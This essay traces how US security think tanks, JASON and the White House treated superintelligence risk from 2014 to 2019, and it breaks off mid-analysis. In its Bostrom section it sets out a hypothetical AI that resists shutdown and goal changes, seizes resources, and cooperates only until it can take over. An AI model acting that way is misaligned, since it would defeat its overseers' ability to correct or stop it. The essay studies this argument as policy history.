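# How US security analysts treated superintelligence and AI extinction risk before 2023

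## The superintelligence argument and the institutions that received it

Superintelligence is a hypothetical intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all domains of interest. In 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published a widely read book arguing that such a machine could escape human control and cause human extinction, and within months Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk issued public warnings too. Over the next eight years, analysts at US security think tanks, the research organizations that advise the Pentagon, Congress and others in foreign policy, wrote a great deal about artificial intelligence, mostly about weapons, intelligence work and competition with China. They wrote very little about superintelligence, and some of that was openly dismissive. Judging that record requires some knowledge of the argument and of what the analysts' clients were paying them to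 study.

### The terms

Narrow AI is AI that is competent in only one task or domain. *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a White House report by the National Science and Technology Council, gave the examples of strategic games, language translation, self-driving vehicles and image recognition.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), or general AI, is a system with human-level competence across a broad range of tasks. Official definitions in these years were stricter. The White House report required behavior at least as advanced as a person's "across the full range of cognitive tasks". JASON's *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), a study for the Pentagon by a group of outside scientists, described machines that can perform "any task that a human might do". A system that could do nearly all office work but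 could not cook a meal would meet the looser definition but not JASON's, so two authors who expect the same machines can give dates for AGI that are decades apart.

Extinction risk is the chance that advanced AI leads to the death of all humans. "Existential risk" is a wider term that also covers a collapse from which humanity never recovers.

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Security writers before 2023 often meant something much smaller by it, such as a weapon behaving unexpectedly, so a think-tank paper full of warnings about control may have nothing to do with superintelligence. They usually blamed brittleness, a system's tendency to fail suddenly outside the conditions it was built or trained for. JASON complained of a similar confusion over the word "autonomy", which can mean free will or merely the ability to follow a complicated set of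 rules. The Navy's X-47B, an unmanned aircraft that can land on a carrier, is autonomous in the rule-following sense and sets no goals of its own.

Some authors preferred the term "transformative AI", meaning AI whose effects on society would be comparable to those of the industrial revolution. AI could meet this definition without thinking like people or being more intelligent than them.

### Bostrom's argument

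Bostrom's *Superintelligence* appeared in July 2014. Two of its main premises come from *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012), which states them more compactly. The argument has four steps.

1. Machines may come to exceed human ability. One route is for a capable AI to design a better one, which designs a better one again, a process that writers on the subject call an intelligence explosion.
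2. Capability and goals are independent. Bostrom called this the orthogonality thesis: in principle almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, a final goal being one that an agent pursues for its own sake. Becoming cleverer does not make a system kinder.
3. Most goals make the same few things useful. Whatever an agent is trying to achieve, it is more likely to succeed if it continues to exist, if nobody alters its goals, and if it has better technology and more resources. Bostrom called this the instrumental convergence thesis.
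4. A system with a decisive lead could not be corrected. The first superintelligence might gain enough of an advantage over everyone else to shape the future as it preferred. By step 3 it would have reasons to resist anyone who tried to switch it off or rewrite its goals, and by now it would be able to.

One of Bostrom's examples is a system whose only final goal is to calculate the decimals of pi. While the system is weak and its makers can unplug it, cooperating with them is the best way to keep calculating. It has a reason to acquire processors and electricity, because they let it calculate more decimals, and a reason to prevent a shutdown, because that would end the calculation. If it later expects to calculate more decimals by destroying humanity than by continuing to cooperate, Bostrom wrote, its behavior "would instantly take a sinister turn". This would not require a malfunction,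 since people might threaten the calculation and are made of matter the system could use. The example presents a problem for anyone who tests such systems, because years of good behavior would look the same whether the machine valued human welfare or was only waiting.

Giving the machine a modest goal, an obvious remedy, might not limit the resources it uses. In a footnote, Bostrom considered the goal of making 32 paperclips. After making them, the system could use spare resources to check repeatedly that there were 32 and that they met the specification. Each check adds less certainty than the last, but the system never has a reason to stop if using resources has no downside for it and it has no better use for them.

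The argument does not require the machine to be malicious or conscious, and it does not depend on when AGI arrives. An analyst who answers that AGI is decades away disputes only the timing of step 1.

Another objection is that explosive growth in machine intelligence may never happen. The National Science and Technology Council thought it "far from certain" that such growth was likely or even possible, and considered gradual improvement past the human level just as plausible. Against step 2, some philosophers hold that a sufficiently intelligent being would grasp moral truths and be motivated by them. Bostrom replied that by intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, and that a system could be superhuman at these while lacking whatever makes moral truths motivating. However, *Bostrom on Superintelligence* (2014), an exposition from the month of the book's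 publication, noted that he supposes a machine could have stable, overwhelming final goals and relies on this possibility to defend the thesis. Nobody had built such a machine in 2014. In a 2016 report that JASON quoted, a panel of prominent AI researchers found no machines with "self-sustaining long-term goals and intent" and thought them unlikely in the near future.

Bostrom hedged step 4, writing that where several powerful agents compete, the reasons for expansion become complicated in ways "that we do not currently fully comprehend". Security analysts mostly study rivalry between states of roughly comparable strength, so they probably found the idea of a single agent that gets ahead of all others and stays ahead the least natural part of the argument.

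### Who pays the analysts, and for what

The largest organizations discussed here run federally funded research and development centers, which are research institutes that private contractors operate for a government agency. Gallo (2026), in *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*, counted 41 of them, serving 12 agencies. The centers have access to government data that ordinary contractors do not, and in exchange they may not compete with industry for federal research contracts. RAND, which began in 1946 as a project of the Army Air Forces, runs four centers, three for the Pentagon and one for the Department of Homeland Security. Together they spent about $235 million of federal research money in fiscal year 2024, according to Gallo. The CNA Corporation, the Institute for Defense Analyses and MITRE operate others, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology operates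 Lincoln Laboratory.

Under federal rules, these centers exist to meet long-term needs, a purpose that MITRE's *FFRDCs—A Primer* (2025) also puts near the front. Their contracts run for up to five years at a time, but agencies usually renew them, and RAND has held its Air Force contract since 1946. Their research is limited by who chooses the questions. Gallo notes that the sponsor of a Pentagon center must approve every piece of work before it goes on contract. RAND says on its website that its research questions are "largely driven by client and grantmaker requests", and it advertises services that range from streamlining procurement and keeping forces ready to assessing future risks. A study of superintelligence could have fitted under that last heading if a sponsor had asked for one. RAND also keeps some philanthropic money for questions that "may be too big, too complex, or too new"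 for its clients, a description that fitted superintelligence in 2014.

The other think tanks get most of their money from grants and donations. *Our Donors*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), lists foundations, companies, trade associations, and the US and allied governments. CSIS and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) focus on defense and strategy. The Atlantic Council and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace work on foreign policy and alliances, and the Brookings Institution covers most areas of public policy.

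Two counts of think tank funding come from critics of the industry. The Center for International Policy traced $1.078 billion from the US government and defense contractors to the top 50 US think tanks between 2014 and 2019. RAND received about 95 percent of it. CNAS received roughly $9 million, the Atlantic Council $8.7 million, CSIS $5 million and Brookings $2.5 million, while Carnegie was not in the top ten. The Quincy Institute's *Big Ideas and Big Money*, covering 2019 to 2023, found that contractors gave the most to the Atlantic Council ($10.2 million), CNAS ($6.6 million) and CSIS ($4.1 million). Foreign governments gave more to some institutions, with $20.8 million going to the Atlantic Council and $17.1 million to Brookings. Many donations are reported only as broad ranges, and both counts used the bottom of each range, so the true totals are higher.

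Ben Freeman, who worked on both counts, has argued that funders also pay for what think tanks leave out. The American Conservative's *Top 50 U.S. Think Tanks Receive Over $1B from Gov, Defense Contractors* quotes him calling "a think tank's silence" one of the most valuable things a funder can buy. When Responsible Statecraft (2021), the Quincy Institute's magazine, asked CNAS about its donors, a spokesman replied that the center takes no institutional positions and strictly follows a policy of intellectual independence.

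The funding figures show that the institutions depended on their funders, but they contain no sign that any funder objected to work on superintelligence. A company that builds aircraft has no obvious stake in whether machines will one day outthink people. The lack of such work fits at least as well with the explanation that hardly anyone with a budget asked for it.

The institutions' readers also pushed them toward near-term questions. CNAS says part of its mission is to prepare "the national security leaders of today and tomorrow". According to the Quincy Institute, think-tank scholars advise Congress and the executive branch on pending bills, write questions for hearings, testify at them and sometimes help to draft the law. CSIS staff testified to the House more often than staff from any other think tank in the two most recent sessions that the brief examined. These institutions have no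 formal time horizon, but a witness at a hearing on next year's defense bill has a few minutes to address legislators who must vote soon, and it is hard to turn a danger with no date into an amendment.

In January 2019 Open Philanthropy, a foundation, gave Georgetown University $55 million over five years to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Open Philanthropy's public record of the grant, *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, lists it under "Potential Risks from Advanced AI" and says that national security policymakers are "often overly focused on technological superiority". CSET's *Funding Policy* says that the center's agenda comes partly from "incoming questions from policymakers" and partly from what its own staff think worth studying, so the donor's concerns did not simply become the center's program.

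### Why official documents matter

Think-tank analysts seldom worked out for themselves what AGI was or when it might arrive, since they could cite an official text. An official definition was useful because the field had no agreed vocabulary. Ilachinski (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for CNA, still described a lack of consensus between academic researchers and the Pentagon on how to define even AI. Citing a White House definition settled the matter with little effort, and government readers were unlikely to dispute it.

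Three bodies supplied most of what analysts needed. The National Science and Technology Council coordinates science policy across the executive branch. JASON advises the government on scientific questions, and the Pentagon's research and engineering office had asked it to explain whether and how recent advances in AI related to AGI. The Congressional Research Service works only for Congress. Its *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2018) gave members a list of military uses, including intelligence analysis, logistics, cyber operations and autonomous vehicles, and the think-tank literature covered largely the same topics.

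Borrowed claims often lost their qualifications. The White House report states that general AI "will not be achieved for at least decades", and presents this as the consensus of private-sector experts. A footnote to the same sentence gives the range of expert opinion as 2030 to centuries from now. The early end of that range was fourteen years away, well within the service life of a warship, so an analyst who copied the sentence without the footnote passed on a much firmer forecast than the experts had made. JASON's study also borrowed one of its two wordings of the definition of AGI from Wikipedia, which it cites in a footnote.

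### Four ways of setting the risk aside

Authors who did not take up the superintelligence risk were not all doing the same thing. The examples in this table are invented.

| What the author does | Example | What counts as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Rejection: says that the risk is false, confused or fictional | "Machines that turn on their makers belong in the cinema." | The author states or endorses a verdict on the risk itself. A jibe at killer robots is not enough. |
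| Deferral: says that the risk may be real but is too distant for present policy | "General AI may prove dangerous, but no one in this Congress will have to deal with it." | The author concedes the possibility and gives time as the reason for not acting. |
| Distraction argument: says that attention to superintelligence takes attention away from nearer dangers of military AI | "Every hour spent on robot overlords is an hour not spent on faulty targeting software." | The author claims a trade-off between the two concerns. |
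| Omission: writes about the long-term security effects of AI without mentioning the risk | A 200-page study of AI and war in 2050 has chapters on drones and swarms and nothing on whether people stay in charge. | The stated scope covers the long term, and a search of the whole text finds no discussion of the risk under any name. |

The four responses can go wrong in different ways. Rejection is a mistake if Bostrom's argument, or something near it, is sound. An analyst who favors deferral can accept every step of the argument and still be wrong, either because AGI comes sooner than forecast or because preparing for it takes longer than the time left. The distraction argument depends on a claim about attention, and a person who thinks the risk is entirely real could make it. Readers can infer very little from omission about what the author believed.

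Real documents fit the table's categories less neatly. The National Science and Technology Council's report deferred concerns about superintelligence, though its remark that superintelligent machines had "long been the subject of science fiction stories" sounds like rejection. The report soberly described a scenario with humans "no longer in control of their destiny at best and extinct at worst", and recommended some attention to it and research on longer-term capabilities. It concluded that such concerns "should have little impact on current policy", because the right policies for the near and medium term were almost the same whether or not the fears were justified.

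JASON came much closer to plain rejection. Its study reported that to most computer scientists, claims of an existential threat from AI "seem at best uninformed". The sentence attributes this view to other people, but the surrounding paragraphs argue for it, so it is fair to treat it as JASON's own. Press coverage then stated the view more strongly. Motherboard's headline, *Elite Scientists Have Told the Pentagon That AI Won't Threaten Humanity*, was a flat prediction that the study had not made.

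Neglect of superintelligence is easy to allege but hard to prove. Slides from an MIT Lincoln Laboratory study (2019) state, under the definition of AI, "We will address: Narrow AI not General AI". This is a normal restriction for a laboratory deciding what to build with existing methods, not evidence of neglect. In a study of the next thirty years, the same restriction would exclude the question of superintelligence before the analysis began.

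## 2014 to 2018: Superintelligence called science fiction or a distraction from military AI

### The warnings of 2014 and 2015

The people who introduced superintelligence to the wider public had no role in defense. In 2014 Stephen Hawking, the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote that the long-term impact of AI depends on "whether it can be controlled at all". The Brookings Institution's *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) repeats the warning. That August Elon Musk speculated on Twitter that AI could be "potentially more dangerous than nukes". In October he told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that AI was probably humanity's "biggest existential threat", as Live Science reported in *Elon Musk* (2014). He also compared building AI to "summoning the demon", a line quoted in Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk*.

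Hawking gave his best-known warning in December 2014, when the BBC asked him about an upgrade to the equipment he used to speak. "The development of full artificial intelligence could spell the end of the human race," he replied, according to the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*. He expected such a machine to redesign itself faster and faster until people could not compete, which is the first step of Bostrom's argument. Rollo Carpenter, who built the chatbot Cleverbot, was less gloomy. He told the BBC he believed that people would stay in charge "for a decently long time", but that a machine cleverer than people might "conceivably" destroy them.

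These short remarks left out Bostrom's explanation of why a machine with a harmless goal might still resist its makers. An official who knew the idea only from newspapers had seen its frightening conclusion and a few celebrity names.

AI researchers took a milder line. On 11 January 2015, more than 70 of them, together with specialists in AI safety, released an open letter, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from CSER, a Cambridge center that studies existential risk. The letter, which the Future of Life Institute published as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), does not mention extinction or superintelligence. Its strongest sentence on safety is "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". Bostrom and Hawking signed, but so did Yann LeCun, the head of Facebook's AI laboratory, who became one of the best-known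 skeptics about the danger. Signing therefore showed only that a person thought safety research was worth doing. Days later Musk gave $10 million for such research, and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots reported the donation with approval.

The campaigners had a different worry, which was the subject of a separate open letter in July 2015. Several thousand researchers asked for a ban on offensive weapons that choose and attack targets beyond meaningful human control. They thought such weapons were years away, not decades, and feared that cheap copies would reach terrorists and dictators. The letter did not discuss machines that outthink humanity. However, Hawking, Musk, Russell and Tegmark signed both letters, so anyone who followed the subject through headlines could easily have taken them for a single campaign.

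### What the Pentagon was debating

The Pentagon was already arguing about AI, mostly because of China and Russia. From 2014 to 2018 its leaders pursued the Third Offset Strategy, which aimed to cancel out the two countries' recent military advances with new technology. Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defense, led the officials behind it, according to RAND's history of the effort (2021). Work explained the name in a speech at CNAS, *Remarks by Defense Deputy Secretary Robert Work* (2015). Twice before, the United States had chosen not to match the Soviet Union tank for tank. In the 1950s it relied on small nuclear weapons for the battlefield, and from the 1970s on precision-guided munitions. The third offset would rely on AI and autonomy.

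Work listed five components:

- Learning machines that react faster than people can, for example against a cyberattack or a salvo of missiles.
- Machines that help people decide, such as the F-35 pilot's helmet, which combines data from all around the aircraft in one display.
- Equipment that assists soldiers directly, including wearable electronics and perhaps exoskeletons.
- Crewed and uncrewed vehicles that fight together, as the Apache helicopter and the Gray Eagle drone already could.
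- Partly autonomous weapons that keep working under jamming and cyberattack, such as a small bomb that can do without GPS.

He expected the 2017 budget to include $12 billion to $15 billion for war games, experiments and demonstrations. All of this was narrow AI, and people gave the machine its purpose in every case, so an official could have run the program without considering a machine with goals of its own. He also said that "humans should be the only ones to decide when to use lethal force", but he made an exception for defenses that have to work at machine speed.

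The program did raise the question of how much killing to delegate to machines. The Pentagon's policy on this was Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012. Defense One's *As AI advances, military leaders mull the 'Terminator conundrum'* (2016) said the rules allowed only a human operator to order a strike, but the directive was looser. It required designs that let commanders and operators exercise appropriate human judgment over the use of force, and it allowed more autonomous weapons if senior officials approved them.

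General Paul Selva, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought the country had to openly settle the question of armed machines with an intelligence of their own. In a January 2016 appearance, transcribed in the Brookings Institution's *Trends in Military Technology and the Future Force* (2016), he was asked about unmanned vehicles and said that building them was relatively simple. Arming a machine that had its own intelligence was the harder problem, which he called the "terminator conundrum". If anyone could build a vehicle with a mind, he asked, "How are we going to know what's in the vehicle's mind"?

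Selva explained the problem by comparing two weapons. Engineers can program one to attack when it detects a particular sound or shape, and can test it until they know precisely what it will do. The other might learn for itself what the target looks like, so it would follow a rule that nobody has written down. He was willing to let a weapon learn and identify a target, but he wanted a person to decide whether to attack.

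This is fairly close to the problem with Bostrom's pi-calculating machine, since past behavior is a poor guide in both cases, but the scale is very different. A vehicle that misjudges its targets can kill the people around it until it runs out of ammunition, but it does not acquire resources or resist correction. Selva returned to the subject in August 2016, when he said that weapons that decide for themselves whether to kill were about ten years away and that "there will be violators" of any international ban, according to the Washington Examiner's *'Terminator conundrum'*. In July 2017 he warned the Senate against unleashing "a set of robots that we don't know how to control", a phrase that would also fit a warning about superintelligence.

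### One film for two fears

The *Terminator* films depict both superintelligence and autonomous weapons. Skynet, a computer network built for defense, becomes self-aware, decides that humans are the enemy and attacks them. The Terminators are the armed robots it sends. Both worries became associated with the films because people worried about superintelligence had something like Skynet in mind, while those worried about autonomous weapons were thinking of something like its robots.

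Journalists used *The Terminator* to discuss both superintelligence and autonomous weapons. AFP's *Hawking warns AI could spell end of human race* (2014) used the film to illustrate a machine that overtakes mankind. A press article that Hot Air (2016) excerpted called it "a common reference in any discussion on autonomous weapons". Paul Scharre, who had helped write the Pentagon's policy on such weapons before moving to CNAS, used the film's name in the title of a set of slides, *The Terminator Dilemma*, simply as a label for lethal autonomous weapons.

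Some press coverage treated superintelligence and autonomous weapons as a single danger. European-Security's *DoD Studies 'Terminator' Weapons Conundrum, Selva Says* opens with the self-aware network from *Terminator* and then turns to Selva's remarks, which were about who decides to fire. The International Business Times headlined its report on his Senate testimony *Sentient killer robots could go rogue, warns top US general*, although the remark it quoted had nothing to do with sentience. Common Dreams (2017) presented the same testimony as an echo of Musk's warning the previous weekend about the survival of civilization. When JASON dismissed claims of an existential threat from AI, Motherboard gave "drones seen by the public as killer robots" as an example of such a threat.

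The confusion mattered because the two dangers need different remedies. Requiring a person to approve every strike is a decent answer to the fear of armed robots, but it does very little about a superintelligence, which could get its way without anyone's permission to fire a missile. An official could give a sensible answer about weapons and leave the audience thinking he had dealt with superintelligence too.

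### The "science fiction" label

Security officials and analysts referred to films and science fiction fairly often in these years, but seldom to make a point about Bostrom's argument. The examples below include two remarks by Work in 2016, one from Air & Space Forces Magazine and one from the Department of Defense's *Remarks to the Association of the U.S. Army Annual Convention*. The 2018 examples come from a press briefing (CNAS's *Transcript*, 2018) and a CNAS primer, *Artificial Intelligence: What Every Policymaker Needs to Know* (2018).

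| Date | Who | Words | Subject | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2016 | Gen. Paul Selva | "terminator conundrum" | Armed machines that choose whom to attack | Brookings Institution |
| September 2016 | Robert Work | The Pentagon is not trying to create "Skynet" | The Third Offset Strategy | Air & Space Forces Magazine |
| October 2016 | Robert Work | "this is not about Skynet and Terminator" | Whether machines will make decisions to kill | Department of Defense |
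| October 2016 | National Science and Technology Council | "long been the subject of science fiction stories" | Superintelligent machines | Its White House report |
| 2017 | Paul Scharre | "The Terminator Dilemma" | Lethal autonomous weapons | Scharre |
| March 2018 | A *Defense News* reporter | "A.I. movie death scenario" | A forecast by Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google | CNAS |
| June 2018 | Robert Work | "indelibly shaped for decades by science fiction writing, television, and movies" | Public attitudes to handing tasks to machines | CNAS primer |

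Only the White House report was unmistakably about superintelligence, and it treated the risk as one for later. Work was answering a question about weapons when he made his remark in October 2016. He said that machines would have to act alone in cyberattacks, electronic warfare and missile salvos, but that people would otherwise make the decisions about lethal force. He added that the right film to think of was *Iron Man*, in which a man wears a powered suit. This was a fair description of the Third Offset, and it didn't commit him to any view about what machines might do in 2050.

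At the CNAS briefing, a reporter told the panel that Schmidt had recently put the movie scenario one to two decades away, and asked how much control people had over the technology. Scharre replied that current systems could be brittle, learn the wrong thing or be fooled by inputs an adversary had designed, and gave the example of software that screens airport baggage. His answer was correct, and useful to anyone buying such software. But it addressed a different question. He neither disputed Schmidt's date nor dismissed the scenario, and the conversation moved on to China.

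Work's preface to the primer comes closest to a considered statement. He had left the Pentagon by then and was co-chairing the CNAS task force on AI. He wrote that democracies need to set boundaries for AI and that decades of fiction have made the public uneasy about it. His examples were *Metropolis* and the *Matrix* films, in which intelligent machines enslave people, and *The Terminator* and *Battlestar Galactica*, in which they kill them. He illustrated a third fear, about jobs, with a nonfiction book by Martin Ford. He argued that "these dystopian outcomes need to be balanced" by visions of what AI could do for medicine, road safety and the economy.

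This passage traces the fear to films without assessing whether it is justified. Many people did get the idea that way, but Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, had his own reasons for worrying. A congressional aide who read only the preface would not have learned that any computer scientist took the possibility seriously. The call for "balance" makes sense as advice about public mood, or about a decision that trades benefits against drawbacks, but it doesn't help anyone judge how likely a catastrophe is. Safer cars, for example, do not change the odds that people lose control of a much more capable machine.

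In Work's defense, this was a short preface to an introductory text, and he was introducing a program that included "safe and responsible uses" of AI. The primer described general AI as "hypothetical" and said that machines lacked general-purpose reasoning "at least for now", and its chapters on safety went further than the preface. Work did not call the risk false in the preface, so it does not count as rejection.

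Few of the best-known documents of the period openly rejected the risk, though JASON's 2017 study clearly did. Most of the remarks in the table express no view on it, and much of the think-tank literature on military AI never mentioned it. Nobody seems to have counted these responses systematically, and a survey of every think-tank paper from 2014 to 2018 might find more rejections. The jokes may also have discouraged people from working on the subject more effectively than an argument would have, but that would be very hard to show.

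### The distraction argument

The worry that talk of superintelligence diverts effort from more useful work predates the debate over ChatGPT. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) traces it to at least a 2016 article in *Nature*. Security analysts of the time seem to have acted on this worry more often than they stated it. One of the clearest think-tank statements of it is a much later Brookings Institution commentary, which urges policymakers and researchers to give "the bulk of their time and energy" to more urgent risks because resources are limited.

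Applied to military AI, the argument runs like this:

1. Attention is limited. A think tank has only so many analysts, and an official has only so many hours.
2. The two topics compete. Time spent on superintelligence comes out of the time available for faulty targeting software and autonomous weapons.
3. The near-term harms are surer. Engineers can already demonstrate brittle and easily fooled systems, and nobody can demonstrate a superintelligence.
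4. So superintelligence should wait.

The conclusion follows from these three premises only with two further assumptions, that more certain harms should come first regardless of their size and that waiting does little harm. Most of the real disagreement is about those assumptions.

One office has limited attention in a given year, but the total can grow over several years because some money is available only for a particular subject. Musk gave $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial, and he was probably not choosing between that and a study of missile guidance. Open Philanthropy was probably not making that choice either when it funded CSET, and its grant also paid for a good deal of work on nearer problems.

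There is a reasonable case that superintelligence draws attention away from duller topics, such as baggage scanners, because it makes a better story. An academic quoted in *Expert views about missing AI narratives* praised the vivid scenarios in Bostrom's and Tegmark's books but cautioned that vividness "doesn't necessarily mean that that's actually where the greatest risk lies".

But the same people often worked on both problems. In a 2017 interview with Motherboard, Tegmark agreed with JASON that existential threats were unlikely in the near term, called autonomous weapons "crucial" and asked for a treaty. Some of the research also overlaps. A method for predicting what a learning system will do outside its training would help with Selva's vehicle and might help with a far more capable machine.

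In *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Seth Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, argued that the division that mattered was between researchers who pursue AI for its intellectual interest and those who want it to benefit society, rather than between "presentists," who focus on near-term AI, and "futurists," who focus on long-term AI. Researchers who want AI to benefit society could support the same professional norms, technical research and policies, whether they worried more about the near term or the long term. Baum conceded that it would often be wise to emphasize near-term AI, because that was what policymakers cared about. His proposal is a good answer to people who think the two camps must be enemies. It is less helpful to a research director who can hire only one person, because some questions about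 superintelligence, such as what governments should do if one laboratory gets far ahead, have no near-term version.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, examined a version of the distraction argument from the years after ChatGPT, in which talk of extinction distracts from present harms by drawing investment into AI and letting technology executives dominate policy discussions. They asked whether each supposed effect exists, whether the talk caused it, and whether it distracts from present harms. They found no evidence that the talk had caused the surge in investment, which ChatGPT explains more simply, and they noted that more money could pay for work on both kinds of risk. The same three questions apply to the military version. Press coverage of superintelligence grew after 2014, but showing that it harmed the study of autonomous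 weapons would take further evidence. The coverage may even have helped, since reporters often used Musk to introduce Selva.

Near-term harms were more certain than superintelligence in 2018, but much of what the Pentagon was debating did not exist yet either. Selva expected weapons that decide for themselves whether to kill in about a decade, and he wanted a national and international debate immediately. Schmidt, as the reporter gave it, put the movie scenario ten to twenty years away. If a danger ten years away deserves a debate now, one fifteen years away is hardly too distant to study, so something other than timing must explain why the two were treated differently. The most plausible explanation is that officers could picture an autonomous tank but not a superintelligence.

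Uncertainty also makes a subject easy to dismiss for bad reasons. In another 2018 paper, *Superintelligence Skepticism as a Political Tool*, Baum compared skepticism about superintelligence with the doubt that companies had spread about global warming and the harms of tobacco. He judged that most of this skepticism was honest so far, but thought AI companies might one day promote it to avoid regulation. Critics after 2022 made nearly the opposite accusation, that companies were promoting the fear of extinction to draw attention away from the harm they were already doing. Companies could do either, whether or not the risk is real.

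*Big bang, low bar*, a reply to a *Nature* editorial that had told people to stop talking about AI doomsday, is named for the principle that the larger a possible disaster is, the less probable it needs to be to deserve attention. For example, with about eight billion people alive, a one in a thousand chance that AI kills everybody is an expected loss of eight million lives, which would justify some work now even if every near-term harm were certain. The usual objection is that such arithmetic can make any sufficiently terrible story look urgent, however thin the evidence. This objection is serious when somebody has made up the probability, as in this example, but much weaker when experts in the field put the danger well above one in a thousand.

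A better defense of waiting is that there was nothing useful to do yet. The White House report took roughly this view of current policy. Nobody in 2016 knew what a dangerous system would look like, and a detailed plan for controlling one might have been worthless by the time anyone needed it. This is a fairly good argument against large programs but a weak one against a single study, because analysts have to study the problem to find out whether there is anything useful to do, and the first competent paper on a neglected question usually adds more than the fiftieth on drone swarms.

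### What the survey experiments found

Hoes and Gilardi tested the claim that stories about extinction distract the public from AI's immediate harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States. Some participants read five headlines with short lead texts about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how large the impact would be. If the claim were true, those who read about the threat to humanity's existence should have been less worried about immediate harms than the control group.

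On the whole, the extinction headlines did not distract participants from AI's immediate harms. The headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. In the first study, they also raised ratings of its capability to cause immediate harms by 0.18 points. That increase was smaller in the third study, at 0.12 points, and was no longer statistically significant once the researchers corrected for the number of hypotheses they were testing. In every group of the third study, participants thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

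In the second study, however, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that just missed significance after the correction. The third study, which was larger, found a difference of 0.11 points in the opposite direction, indistinguishable from zero. These results suggest that reading a few headlines does not reliably make people care less about present harms, though years of coverage might have an effect that a single-session study cannot detect.

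These findings are weak evidence about think tanks. A participant can rate two dangers highly without giving anything up, whereas a research director who hires a specialist in superintelligence has one less salary to spend on everything else. Dangers can therefore compete for money even if they don't compete for concern. The participants were also members of the public in 2024, and the harms they rated were mostly civilian. At a defense research center, the sponsor approves the list of projects, so an analyst's private worry may not affect it at all.

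Better evidence that superintelligence was a distraction would be studies on military AI that went unfunded because the money had gone to superintelligence. Security think tanks did so little work on superintelligence before 2019 that there could be few such studies.

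## 2016 to 2019: How the line between narrow and general AI postponed the question

From late 2016, analysts had a more respectable reason than films or distraction for leaving superintelligence out of their work. Every existing AI system was narrow, and a superintelligence would have to be general. The distinction was useful for separating a chess program from a machine that could do whatever a person can, but it didn't establish when general AI would arrive. Officials added a forecast, which other authors repeated with fewer and fewer of its qualifications.

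### A forecast with a watch list

The National Science and Technology Council prepared the White House's October 2016 report on AI after five public workshops and a call for comments that drew 161 responses. It concluded that fears of superintelligence should not be "the main driver" of AI policy and "should have little impact on current policy", mainly because the right near-term policies were almost the same whether or not those fears were justified. It said the best way to prepare for "longer-term speculative risks" was to work on the security, privacy and safety problems that AI already had, while funding research on longer-term capabilities.

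This advice rested on the Council's view that a "broad chasm" seemed to separate narrow AI from general AI, and that decades of attempts to cross it by expanding narrow solutions had made "little headway". According to a footnote, this was because each narrow application had apparently needed its own methods, so nobody had been able to extend one solution to cover everything. Another footnote cited the AI pioneer Herbert Simon's 1957 prediction that computers would beat people at chess within a decade, which took forty years. The Council called it "tempting but incorrect" to watch a machine solve one task and imagine that it could soon do many others.

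The report also described what progress toward general AI might look like. Officials had asked researchers how the government could tell that general AI was approaching, and the researchers gave three kinds of answer:

- A single system handles a wider range of loosely defined tasks. The example was a robot as good as a person at all routine housecleaning.
- A single method does work that used to require several different ones.
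- Researchers solve a particular technical problem, most often transfer learning, in which a system applies what it learned on one task to another. A program trained to translate English into Spanish might then learn to translate Chinese into French, or to write Russian poetry, much more quickly.

The Council recommended that its subcommittee watch for such milestones, report on them regularly to senior officials and revise the list as expert opinion changed. It also asked companies to warn the government when a milestone was close, and noted that monitoring would become harder if competition made the laboratories secretive. This was the most defensible form of deferral, because it specified which milestones should end the waiting and who should watch for them.

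People who worried about superintelligence disagreed about the White House's 2016 report on AI. In *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the problem, called the report "very promising" and pointed to its support for research on longer-term capabilities. Bill Hibbard, who had published a book on superintelligent machines in 2002, argued in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI* that the government had underrated the technology and so made weak recommendations on transparency. They probably disagreed because MIRI was comparing the report with the silence it was used to, and Hibbard with what he thought the problem required.

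### What JASON told the Pentagon

JASON reported three months later. Its sponsor, the Pentagon's research and engineering office, wanted general AI. In its statement of work, the office wrote that existing robots coped badly with the open, uncertain environments that matter to the military, and concluded that "we must develop the science base for general machine intelligence". It then asked whether the necessary breakthroughs had happened. JASON answered that "generally speaking" they had not, because AI was still advancing one domain at a time. Even self-driving cars, which deal with partly unknown surroundings, had not come from "elements of general intelligence". JASON advised the Pentagon to keep its spending on AGI "modest" and to put more into AI that assists people.

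As budget advice in January 2017, this was reasonable. The trouble starts where JASON used the same distinction to judge the danger.

Some of that judgment rested on distinguishing "autonomy" as freedom of will from "autonomy" as the ability to follow a complicated set of rules. JASON's examples of rule-following included the Sea Hunter, a 130-foot unmanned ship for tracking submarines, and a South Korean robot sentry that asks for a spoken password and can shoot anyone who gets it wrong. JASON wrote that such systems were "not even a small step" toward autonomy in the AGI sense, which it described as the ability to "set independent goals or intent". This is fair as a remark about engineering, since adding more rules to a robot sentry will not turn it into a general intelligence.

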